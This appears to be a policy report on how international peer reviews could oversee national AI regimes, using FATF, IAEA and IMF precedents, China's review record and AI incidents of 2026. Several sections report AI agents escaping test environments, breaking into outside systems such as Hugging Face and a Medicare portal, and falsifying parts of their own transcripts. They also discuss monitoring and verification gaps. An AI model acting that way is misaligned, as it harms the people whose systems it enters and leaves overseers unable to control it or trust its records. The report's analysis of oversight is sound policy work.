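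Security researchers offer a precedent for the fifth step. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for faults in software, normally gives a company 90 days to repair a fault before publishing the details. An AI review body could tell the public that a serious fault in a laboratory had gone unrepaired for a year, but it should not publish the details, because they could let someone steal a model.

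### How a government could defeat the design

A host could abuse the annex by moving embarrassing findings into it. It could claim, for example, that a shortage of qualified staff is itself a security weakness because an attacker might exploit it. The NRC's paper on a third mission shows how easily officials treat such information as sensitive. The paper and five of its six enclosures carried no restriction of their own, but Gavrilas marked the sixth, an estimate of the staff time and money the options would require, as sensitive internal information. That may have been an ordinary precaution before a budget decision, but the same practice in an AI review could hide one of the most useful findings.

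Exceptions also tend to grow. In June 2022 the IMF began deleting certain results of a new debt model from published reports because those results might upset markets. The rule was meant to be temporary, but two years and about 150 assessments later, IMF staff proposed keeping it until they had more experience. They had seen no sign that the deleted results were market-sensitive. In 2023, 38% of published country reports had deletions, or 15% not counting those of the debt results.

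A closed list and a public sentence for each finding would make this abuse visible. If nine of 14 findings have material in the annex, and all nine concern security, readers can judge whether the host is abusing the annex. The panel of three officials is a weaker safeguard. It can judge whether a staff shortage is a secret, but foreign officials cannot check a host's claim that a sentence would expose an intelligence source.

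A host can also exclude a subject from the review. The NRC's staff planned to leave matters involving weapons-grade material out of any review, and a government could do the same with AI models that its armed forces use. The public report should therefore begin by listing what the host excluded, because readers may otherwise take silence about a subject as approval.

The annex creates a problem if rivals take part. A government will not describe a weakness in its leading developer to a country it suspects of trying to steal the model, even in general terms. The host could limit the annex to countries it trusts, but the others would have read only part of the report and might reasonably refuse to endorse its ratings.

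Publicly noting that a government has refused to publish its report works only if that government dislikes being named. Bahrain, Djibouti, El Salvador, Panama and Zimbabwe each withheld at least one report that the IMF's Executive Board considered in 2023, and the IMF names them in a public table. A country with leading AI developers could accept that small embarrassment too, and might tell its voters that it had protected national secrets.

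## What does China's record in international reviews show?

China has let outsiders examine its banks, nuclear regulator, aviation authority, economic policy and human rights record. It has usually changed its laws when reviewers found technical gaps, although some changes took years. It has resisted most when a finding could help a rival government or weaken the Communist Party's political control. Most frontier developers outside the United States are Chinese, so anyone designing AI reviews needs to know which response to expect.

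### Money laundering

China became a full member of FATF in 2007. For China's next evaluation, FATF asked IMF staff to lead the team. The team visited Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen from 9 to 27 July 2018 and, by the People's Bank of China's count, interviewed more than 900 people from over 100 institutions. FATF's plenary adopted the report in February 2019, when an American Treasury official was FATF president. Liu Xiangmin, a Chinese central bank official, succeeded him that July, so a Chinese official led FATF while China was in enhanced follow-up.

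For effectiveness, China received three substantial ratings, four moderate and four low. The assessors thought it did well at recovering criminal assets and prosecuting terrorist financing. The executive summary also described domestic coordination as well established (FATF, 2019). The low ratings covered precautions by banks and other businesses, transparency about who owns companies, and two kinds of financial sanctions. FATF's *China's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019) called China's work on these sanctions poor and told it to "fundamentally strengthen its legal framework". This gap is politically significant because the sanctions include UN measures against North Korea, China's neighbour and ally.

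China then improved its technical ratings:

| Rating for the 40 Recommendations | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Largely compliant | 15 | 22 | 22 |
| Partially compliant | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Non-compliant | 6 | 6 | 4 |

China's 18 unsatisfactory ratings in 2019 were below the limit of 20 then used for referral to FATF's grey-list review group, but they would have led to a referral under the thresholds FATF set in 2024. China was also one moderate rating short of a referral for poor effectiveness.

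In its first follow-up, in October 2020, FATF reviewed three areas and raised China's ratings in two, but not the rating for its financial intelligence unit (Byrne, 2020, *Lack of powers for FIU hurting China’s AML reputation, says FATF*). It raised that rating a year later (FATF, 2021, *China's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing*). China was slower to improve its six worst ratings, which concerned sanctions against weapons proliferation, the ownership of companies and trusts, and businesses such as estate agents. By 2022 four of these remained, and China was still in enhanced follow-up, ThePrint reported.

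The third follow-up report (FATF 2022) did not assess China's progress on effectiveness. The rise from 22 satisfactory ratings to 31 therefore concerns laws and powers, and does not show that Chinese banks or prosecutors perform better. China opened a register of companies' real owners in November 2024, and a revised anti-money-laundering law has imposed duties on more businesses outside finance since January 2025. FATF had criticized both areas, but Beijing also wanted to catch corrupt officials and stop money leaving the country. A new evaluation should test the results before FATF's current round ends in June 2031.

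### Nuclear safety

The IAEA sent a regulatory review mission to China in July 2010 and a follow-up in 2016, two years later than its current guidelines recommend. China was building reactors faster than any other country, and the first team's main concern was whether the regulator had enough staff, money and legal authority to keep pace. The follow-up team found that China had carried out most of the advice, but said more work was needed on ageing plants and radioactive waste.

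The regulator grew considerably between the two visits, and China's legislature passed a nuclear safety law in 2017, the year after the second. The reviewers deserve only part of the credit, because the Fukushima accident happened eight months after their first visit. The government responded to the accident by suspending approvals of new reactors and ordering its own safety checks.

China has also supplied reviewers. Liu Hua, a Chinese regulator, sat on the team that examined Japan in 2007. He later headed China's nuclear regulator and became a deputy director general of the IAEA. Another Chinese reviewer took part in the 2010 mission to the United States. Supplying reviewers gives China some influence over how they apply the standards, and its officials learn how other regulators work. Chinese companies sell reactors abroad, so a good report on their home regulator is commercially useful.

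### The exchange rate

China's dispute with the IMF shows that even a technical subject can provoke resistance. In June 2007 the IMF adopted a decision under which its staff were expected to say whether a currency was in "fundamental misalignment". China objected. Members of the US Congress were already demanding tariffs on the grounds that China kept its currency cheap to help its exporters, and the IMF's label would have supported their case.

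The IMF completed no consultation with China between 2006 and July 2009. In June 2009 it told its staff that they no longer had to use the label, which China disliked, and it completed the consultation within weeks.

China kept the 2009 IMF report private but published the 2010 one, in which IMF staff still judged its currency substantially undervalued, and it has generally published the reports since. This suggests that China objected less to the economic judgment than to a formal label that another government could use against it. China also had more to gain from cooperation by then, since it was seeking a larger share of IMF votes and a place for its currency in the basket that determines the value of the IMF's reserve asset. It obtained both in 2016.

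### Human rights and laboratories

Every UN member also undergoes the Universal Periodic Review, in which other states question it about its human rights record every four to five years and make recommendations that it may accept or decline. China has attended all four of its reviews. At the most recent one, in January 2024, about 160 states spoke for less than a minute each and made 428 recommendations. China accepted 290, rejected 98, and gave a partial or non-committal answer to the other 40.

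China's 68% acceptance rate is weak evidence of reform, because friendly governments asked it to continue policies it already had, and China described many of the recommendations it accepted as already carried out. It rejected calls to act on the UN human rights office's 2022 report on Xinjiang, which found possible crimes against humanity. China can take part in the review without conceding anything on the subjects it considers most dangerous.

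China has resisted inspections more firmly. In July 2021 the World Health Organization proposed a second study of the origins of Covid-19 that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China had admitted an international team earlier that year, but its deputy health minister rejected this plan outright. China would probably also refuse to let a foreign team into a Chinese AI laboratory after a serious accident, because the findings could again support accusations that China had harmed the rest of the world.

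### The United States on the same measures

China's record looks less unusual beside that of the United States.

| Review | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| FATF evaluation | Poor ratings on company ownership; opened a register five years after its 2019 report | The same weakness; passed a law after nearly 15 years, then exempted most companies |
| IAEA regulatory review | Mission in 2010, follow-up in 2016 | Mission in 2010, limited to power plants; follow-up in 2014 |
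| IMF | No completed consultation for almost three years | Refused an assessment of its financial sector from 2004 to 2007 |
| Universal Periodic Review | Attended all four | Attended three, then stayed away in November 2025 |

Both countries have accepted nuclear reviewers, kept the IMF away from a sensitive subject, and taken years to deal with anonymous companies, so one-party rule does not explain all of China's resistance. Large countries can delay a review because the other members need them more than they need the review.

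Assessors in the United States can check official claims against court records, newspapers and congressional inquiries. In China, journalists and company employees take a much greater risk if they contradict the government, so the same rating may rest on weaker evidence for China, even if officials in both countries give assessors equal access.

What rivals could do with a bad verdict, and whether it would touch the Party's authority, predict China's resistance to a review better than its say in the standard or its concern for reputation. Technical subject matter cannot explain why China cooperates with some reviews and resists others, because exchange rates are technical too and China disputed the IMF's review of them. A say in the standard probably helps. China has supplied FATF's president, and a Chinese official headed ICAO's secretariat from 2015 to 2021. But China also had a director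 on the IMF's board when the Fund adopted the 2007 decision behind the exchange-rate dispute. Reputation matters mainly when it brings something concrete, such as reactor sales or membership of FATF.

These patterns come from a handful of cases, and in most of them several causes would have led China to act the same way. They make it reasonable to expect China to join a review of AI regulation if it had helped write the standard and a poor result carried no penalty. But the cases do not show that China would be candid in such a review, or that it would keep cooperating if the United States made access to chips depend on the result.

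Beijing's reaction to outside criticism of its laws also depends on who makes it. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that on 1 December 2026 China's commerce ministry accused the United States of malicious interference in China's internal affairs, after the US government warned investors about new Chinese laws. FATF had criticized Chinese law more bluntly, but under rules that China had accepted and helped to apply.

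### What a reviewer of Chinese AI oversight would find

China regulates AI services more directly than Britain or the American federal government. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. In practice, officials test the model with their own questions before allowing its release. Filings are routine. Headlines on the Chinese business site Yicai list two newly filed services in Beijing in July 2026 and two in Shanghai in September.

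A technical document from February 2024, which became the basis for a national standard, sets out how companies should prepare. It lists 31 risks and sets a minimum of 2,000 questions for the test bank. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a separate list of forbidden subjects. Most of the 31 risks concern the content of answers, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination or breaches of privacy, rather than whether a model could break into a power grid. A separate framework from the same standards committee, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is not binding.

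The five tests adapted from nuclear safety, applied as strictly as to the EU, Britain and the United States, give this result:

| Test | China | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Reading: partly met | Providers of public services must explain their training data and algorithms on request |
| Entry | Reading: partly met | Authorities can inspect those services and demand technical help |
| Suspension | Reading: partly met | Authorities can order a provider to suspend a service, but the rules do not cover models a company uses only internally |
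| Publication | Reading: partly met | CAC publishes lists of filed services but seldom its reasons |
| Independence | Reading: not met | CAC is also the office of a Party commission that promotes digital development |

On this reading, China has more of the necessary powers than Britain or the American federal government. That might make China more willing to accept a review and the United States less willing. But CAC acquired most of these powers to control information. Reviewers who gave China credit for them would risk endorsing censorship, so they should ask for cases in which officials delayed or changed a model because of a severe safety risk. If the only cases on file involved deleting political answers, reviewers should rate effectiveness low, however strong the law.

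The expertise lies outside CAC, among the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association, launched in early 2025, is China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It links institutions such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and represents Chinese researchers abroad, but it has no regulatory powers. Reviewers would need CAC's permission to see files and the association's members to explain the tests, and neither body could make commitments for the other.

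China does not belong to the Network. This is weak evidence of its attitude to reviews, because the Network does not run reviews, and the United States and its partners formed it without China. But Chinese specialists have therefore had no part in the Network's joint tests or guidance, and Beijing could reasonably object to a standard that relied on either. When asked in November about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, China's foreign ministry criticized "closed and exclusive small circles", China News Service reported. The ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

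Some influential Chinese experts favour measures that a review could examine. At a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December, several of them rejected American executives' calls to slow AI development. But Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reporting, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He did not propose the international audits that civil aviation also uses.

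### The dialogue with the United States

China and the United States have begun to discuss AI safety directly. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). Officials held the first session during trade talks in the United States from 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and another round of talks in November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)).

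Part of the US-China AI dialogue's agenda overlaps with peer review, though the dialogue is not itself a peer review. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. China's public summary was vaguer and did not mention testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government had said who would staff the channel or which incidents would count.

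A more detailed Chinese version appeared in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. It proposed that the two countries agree on grades of risk, what each must report and how quickly, and the consequences of failing to report. Such consequences would make the channel stricter than most peer reviews, although the commentary does not commit the Chinese government. In the Chinese business publication Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

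An AI incident channel between the United States and China cannot work unless each government learns of incidents in its own country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents. Each would then have a practical reason to ask how the other's reporting system works, which is one of the questions in a peer review. They could start by exchanging their reporting rules and the dates when officials learned of past incidents, without showing each other any models.

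Rivalry between the US and China could prevent even this. Washington tightened its chip controls in November, and Beijing has proposed export controls on some Chinese AI tools that can hack, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Officials in either country may therefore withhold details of a dangerous model from the other.

The two sides set the next session for 27 November, United Daily News reported about a week beforehand. By 4 December, neither government appeared to have announced that the session had taken place or been cancelled. China's commerce ministry had publicized the first meeting of a new US–China trade council only a day after it happened, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first meeting of trade council*, so the silence makes a delay somewhat more likely. But the two governments may also have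 met and chosen not to announce it.

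## What would a review of national AI regimes miss?

A peer review could miss some of a country's most dangerous AI even if the government answered every question honestly and published the result. Reviewers study the rules and the officials who enforce them, so they learn little about systems the rules exempt, models a company has not released, changes made after their visit, or facts hidden from the regulator.

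### Military and intelligence systems

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", so reviewers working from the act would have no requirements against which to judge them. This exclusion, in Article 2(3), covers private contractors as well as armies and intelligence agencies. Because of the word "exclusively", if a contractor builds a surveillance system for an army and later sells it to the police, the act applies to the police version but not the army's. The EU could not easily have set requirements for the excluded systems, because its treaties leave national security to the member states.

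The American and British AI institutes work with defence agencies but do not supervise them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, leads unclassified tests of whether commercial models could threaten national security, and coordinates with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon also buys from the companies whose models the centre tests. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon follows its own rules on military AI, including a directive requiring senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

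Britain's AI Security Institute works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, which has its own directive on dependable AI. Reviewers who spent a week at the institute might learn what its staff tell the armed forces about commercial models, but not how the armed forces use them.

Nuclear safety reviews also exclude military facilities. The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only civilian power plants on land, and IAEA regulatory review missions do not examine weapons factories. Even safeguards inspectors have no general right to examine the weapons programmes of the five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes.

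Serious failures can occur outside that boundary. The US Energy Department regulates nuclear safety at its own weapons plants, which included Rocky Flats in Colorado, where plutonium parts for warheads were made. The FBI raided the plant in June 1989, and in 1992 its former operator, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and agreed to a fine of $18.5 million. A foreign team reviewing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in those years would have had no reason to look at Rocky Flats, because the commission did not regulate it.

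A military exemption would remove more from an AI review than from a nuclear one. Countries generally make warheads and electricity at different sites, but a developer can sell the same model to a hospital and an army. A government could also take a civilian project out of the review by declaring it a national security programme.

Foreign reviewers are unlikely to see classified systems, so the best available remedy is a domestic overseer with security clearance. In 1988 Congress created such an overseer, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, for the American weapons plants. The board cannot order a plant to close, but it is independent of the Energy Department, and the energy secretary must respond to its recommendations. Reviewers of an AI regime could ask whether military AI has a similar overseer, who decides that a system counts as military, and who can challenge that decision.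 If a model has both military and civilian versions, they could also check that the civilian version stays under civilian rules. They would still have to take the quality of the secret oversight largely on trust.

### What developers must do before release

Most duties in the AI Act begin when a company puts a model on the EU market. The act defines a model's provider as someone who develops it and places it on the market, and excludes research, testing and development before that point. A recital, part of the act's explanatory introduction, suggests that purely internal use normally does not count as placing a model on the market, but also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Lawyers can therefore argue about which duties a company has to the European Commission if it only uses its most powerful model internally.

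California's law covers internal use more directly, because it requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of the risks from that use. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule in writing. The California Legislature made the summaries confidential and exempted them from the state's public records law.

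| Stage | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of knowing that the model will reach it | No duty to notify |
| Internal use | No clear duty if the company never releases the model | Confidential summaries of catastrophic risk, usually every three months |
| Before release | Evaluate the most powerful models, reduce systemic risks and prepare technical documents | Publish the model's capabilities and limits and the results of safety assessments |
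| After an incident | Report serious incidents without undue delay | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

California's definitions leave out many incidents. A bill analysis by the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Critical safety incidents include harm from such a risk, loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. An agent that breaks into another organization's computers without hurting anyone may fall outside these categories.

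### Who knew about the incidents of 2026, and when

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face recognized the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI then announced its role on its website, as SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* reported.

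Other developers had similar incidents. In July Anthropic said that its Claude models had escaped their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Google and Meta had also disclosed cases of their agents accessing external systems, according to Jose and Thomas (2026), *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*.

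The best-documented delay was in Australia. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. The portal held aggregate figures rather than patient records, and OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen any personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

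| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal, and the government does not detect it | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach after searching old test and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff read the email | 84 |
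| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and then at least 29 days to email the Australian government about it. Officials had the email for 14 days before the public heard about the breach.

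### Would reviewers have found the missing duty?

Reviewers could have found from public documents that developers had no duty to report to the Australian government. In August 2025 a report drawing on 64 experts concluded that no Australian regulator was addressing the risks of general-purpose models, according to the press release *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (EIN Presswire, 2025). In its National AI Plan, the government then dropped its earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails. The plan created an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million in funding but no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify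 the government.

This finding alone would probably not have changed much, because Australian ministers had already considered and rejected mandatory rules. The breach changed their position within weeks. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a regulator and compulsory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review but has not released the full report. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The new duties are still proposals, and Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not said when they would start or which companies they would cover.

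Reviewers might have contributed more by testing what happened after a warning arrived. OpenAI emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff dealt with the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. The AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. A timed exercise like the one in the suggested pilot could have exposed these delays before a real warning came.

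Foreign reviewers could hardly have found the breach. The Australian government had not noticed it, and OpenAI found it only by searching billions of runs. A reporting duty would have shortened only the time between discovery and report. Suppose Australia had applied California's 15-day limit to any unauthorized access by an agent. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, it would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did.

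Australia could have shortened the first 54 days only by requiring developers to monitor their models during training and testing. Engadget reported that OpenAI asked California in August to add such a requirement to its AI safety law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that State Senator Scott Wiener considered it a mistake that the existing law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

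The best remedy is to extend the reference standard to everything a developer does before release. Reviewers would then ask whether the law requires developers to monitor agents during training, testing and internal use, search past runs after discovering an escape, and warn the owner of any system an agent has entered. They would also need to ask which companies the law applies to. Australia's proposed rules would apply to frontier developers that want to operate there, so the government could demand reports from an American company as a condition of access to its market. A country whose market matters less to developers would depend more on American law.

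### A six-year cycle and a seven-week lead

FATF plans to evaluate each country about every six years, a cycle designed for a field that changes much more slowly than AI. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the median model to take the lead held it for about seven weeks. Six years is about 313 weeks, and 313 divided by seven is about 45. The same calculation for other intervals gives these results:

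| Interval | Weeks | Number of seven-week leads |
|---|---|---|
| The suggested pilot, from first questions to discussion of the reports | 39 | About 6 |
| A complete FATF evaluation, at its longest | 78 | About 11 |
| FATF's current cycle | 313 | About 45 |
| The IAEA's recommended interval between reviews | 522 | About 75 |

These figures illustrate the difference in pace rather than predict how often the lead will change. The number of changes depends on the mean length of a lead, which can be much longer than the median if a few models lead for a long time, as GPT-4 did after its release in 2023. A new leader may also be only slightly better than the last.

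Most findings about legal powers stay accurate when a better model appears. For example, a new model does not change whether a regulator can demand a developer's test results. Japan's inspection law changed so little that much of the IAEA's 2007 criticism of it still applied in 2016. Findings about independence can last as long, unless a government moves the regulator or replaces its leaders.

A review's technical findings go out of date much faster. A regulator's staff may know how to test this year's models but not next year's, and a compute threshold can stop covering the most dangerous systems. Reviewers who praised a regulator in early 2026 for its tests of individual chatbots would have needed to reassess it in late August, when METR reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had communicated with one another during tests in July. Ho and colleagues expected in 2023 that rapid progress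 would make it difficult for an international body to keep its standards up to date.

Political decisions can also make a review's legal findings out of date, even if the technology doesn't change. Australia promised a regulator eleven months after releasing a plan without mandatory guardrails. About a year after FATF raised the United States' rating for its law requiring companies to report their owners, the Treasury exempted most companies from the requirement.

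More frequent full reviews would exhaust both the hosts and the few qualified reviewers. It would be better to let technical findings expire, perhaps after one year, and keep legal findings until the law or the institution changes. A serious incident, a new statute or a major new capability could trigger a short review of only the affected questions. A government can review a narrow problem quickly, as Australia did when it published the recommendations of its rapid review 47 days after disclosing the Medicare breach. Foreign reviewers would need longer unless the host had agreed in advance to admit them, because negotiating the terms of a visit could take longer than the review.

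### Secret training runs and false statements

Reviewers depend on the host government's honesty and knowledge. A government could hide a training run in a military data centre. A developer could also lie to its own government, and honest officials would then repeat the lie to the reviewers. The Japanese utility TEPCO falsified nuclear safety records before 2002, and foreign experts who relied on the regulator's files would have been as badly informed as the regulator.

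A review can still make lying harder. According to National Law Review, California can fine a large developer for materially false statements about its compliance, and it protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Reviewers could ask whether officials have ever checked a developer's statement against independent evidence, and they could interview former employees without officials or managers present. But interviews will reveal a secret project only if reviewers find someone who knows about it and is willing to talk.

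Technical verification could provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's honesty about the training run. Belfield describes a system in which developers tell their government about a frontier training run in advance and large data centres report how they use their chips. Under one proposal he cites, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be in use for an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is calculating. Inspectors might also need to enter the data centre to check the chips for tampering.

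Random checks can be effective even if the auditor tests only a small share of the chips. Suppose a developer secretly uses 1% of the chips on an official register, and each of them would fail the challenge. If the auditor tests 300 chips at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

Checks based on a chip register have no chance of catching a developer that uses smuggled, unregistered chips. An international body would therefore also need chip makers' sales records and some way to look for undeclared data centres. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need about five gigawatts of electricity, comparable to the output of the largest nuclear power stations. A site of that size would be hard to hide. Developers could hide a run more easily if they learned to spread it over many smaller sites, and Belfield accepted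 that such advances would weaken his proposals.

Chip checks cannot show what a finished model can do or whether a company has reported an escape honestly. A government would need embedded evaluators to find out. These are outside experts who work inside the developer for long periods. They would need to use unreleased models, read the original records of tests and incidents, question staff without a manager's permission, and report to someone other than the company.

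METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a brief version of this arrangement. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had planned only one visit, but OpenAI invited them back to clarify questions from their first report, and again after their second report to give them more complete data. The investigators received more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which someone reviewing a national regulator would not normally see.

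The terms of the investigation also show why access granted by the developer is not enough. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents, its own inquiry and its planned remedies. It could also remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms, although METR said the deletions did not affect its conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. To its credit, it also acknowledged that some drafting and redaction decisions reflected a concern that companies might stop inviting outsiders. IMF staff had similar reasons to be cautious with powerful members.

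The Medicare breach of 19 June happened a week before the period METR examined. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, three days before the investigators' last visit, but the Australian government heard nothing until September. Permanent evaluators with access to every incident record could have noticed the breach at about the time OpenAI did. They might then have alerted the Australian government sooner, depending on whom they were allowed to tell.

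A fuller investigation would also take longer. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to establish whether particular training runs caused an agent's misconduct and whether the developer's fixes would work, which METR says could take weeks or months.

### Inspectors have blind spots too

Defenders of peer review can fairly reply that inspectors also miss things. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and reported no diversion. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. The IAEA later gained wider powers, but only in states that choose to sign an additional agreement.

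An inspector visiting OpenAI in July 2026 could likewise have missed the Medicare breach. The company had not yet found it in its own records, so it could have answered every question truthfully without revealing the breach. The records may also be unreliable. METR estimated that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

States with frontier developers may never admit foreign inspectors, who would find nothing without access. Ho and colleagues thought monitoring might be feasible for smaller-scale rivalries, but monitoring only those would leave out the United States and China.

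Still, inspectors have some chance of discovering a lie, while reviewers who see only the regulator's files have very little. Reviewers can partly make up for this by pressing governments to give their own regulators the access they refuse to foreigners. Under Australia's plans, the AI Safety Institute would independently assess models, and the new regulator could penalize companies that refuse. Reviewers could later ask for a case in which the institute had found something a developer left out. The institute will need skilled staff to find such omissions, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has already asked where the government will find them.
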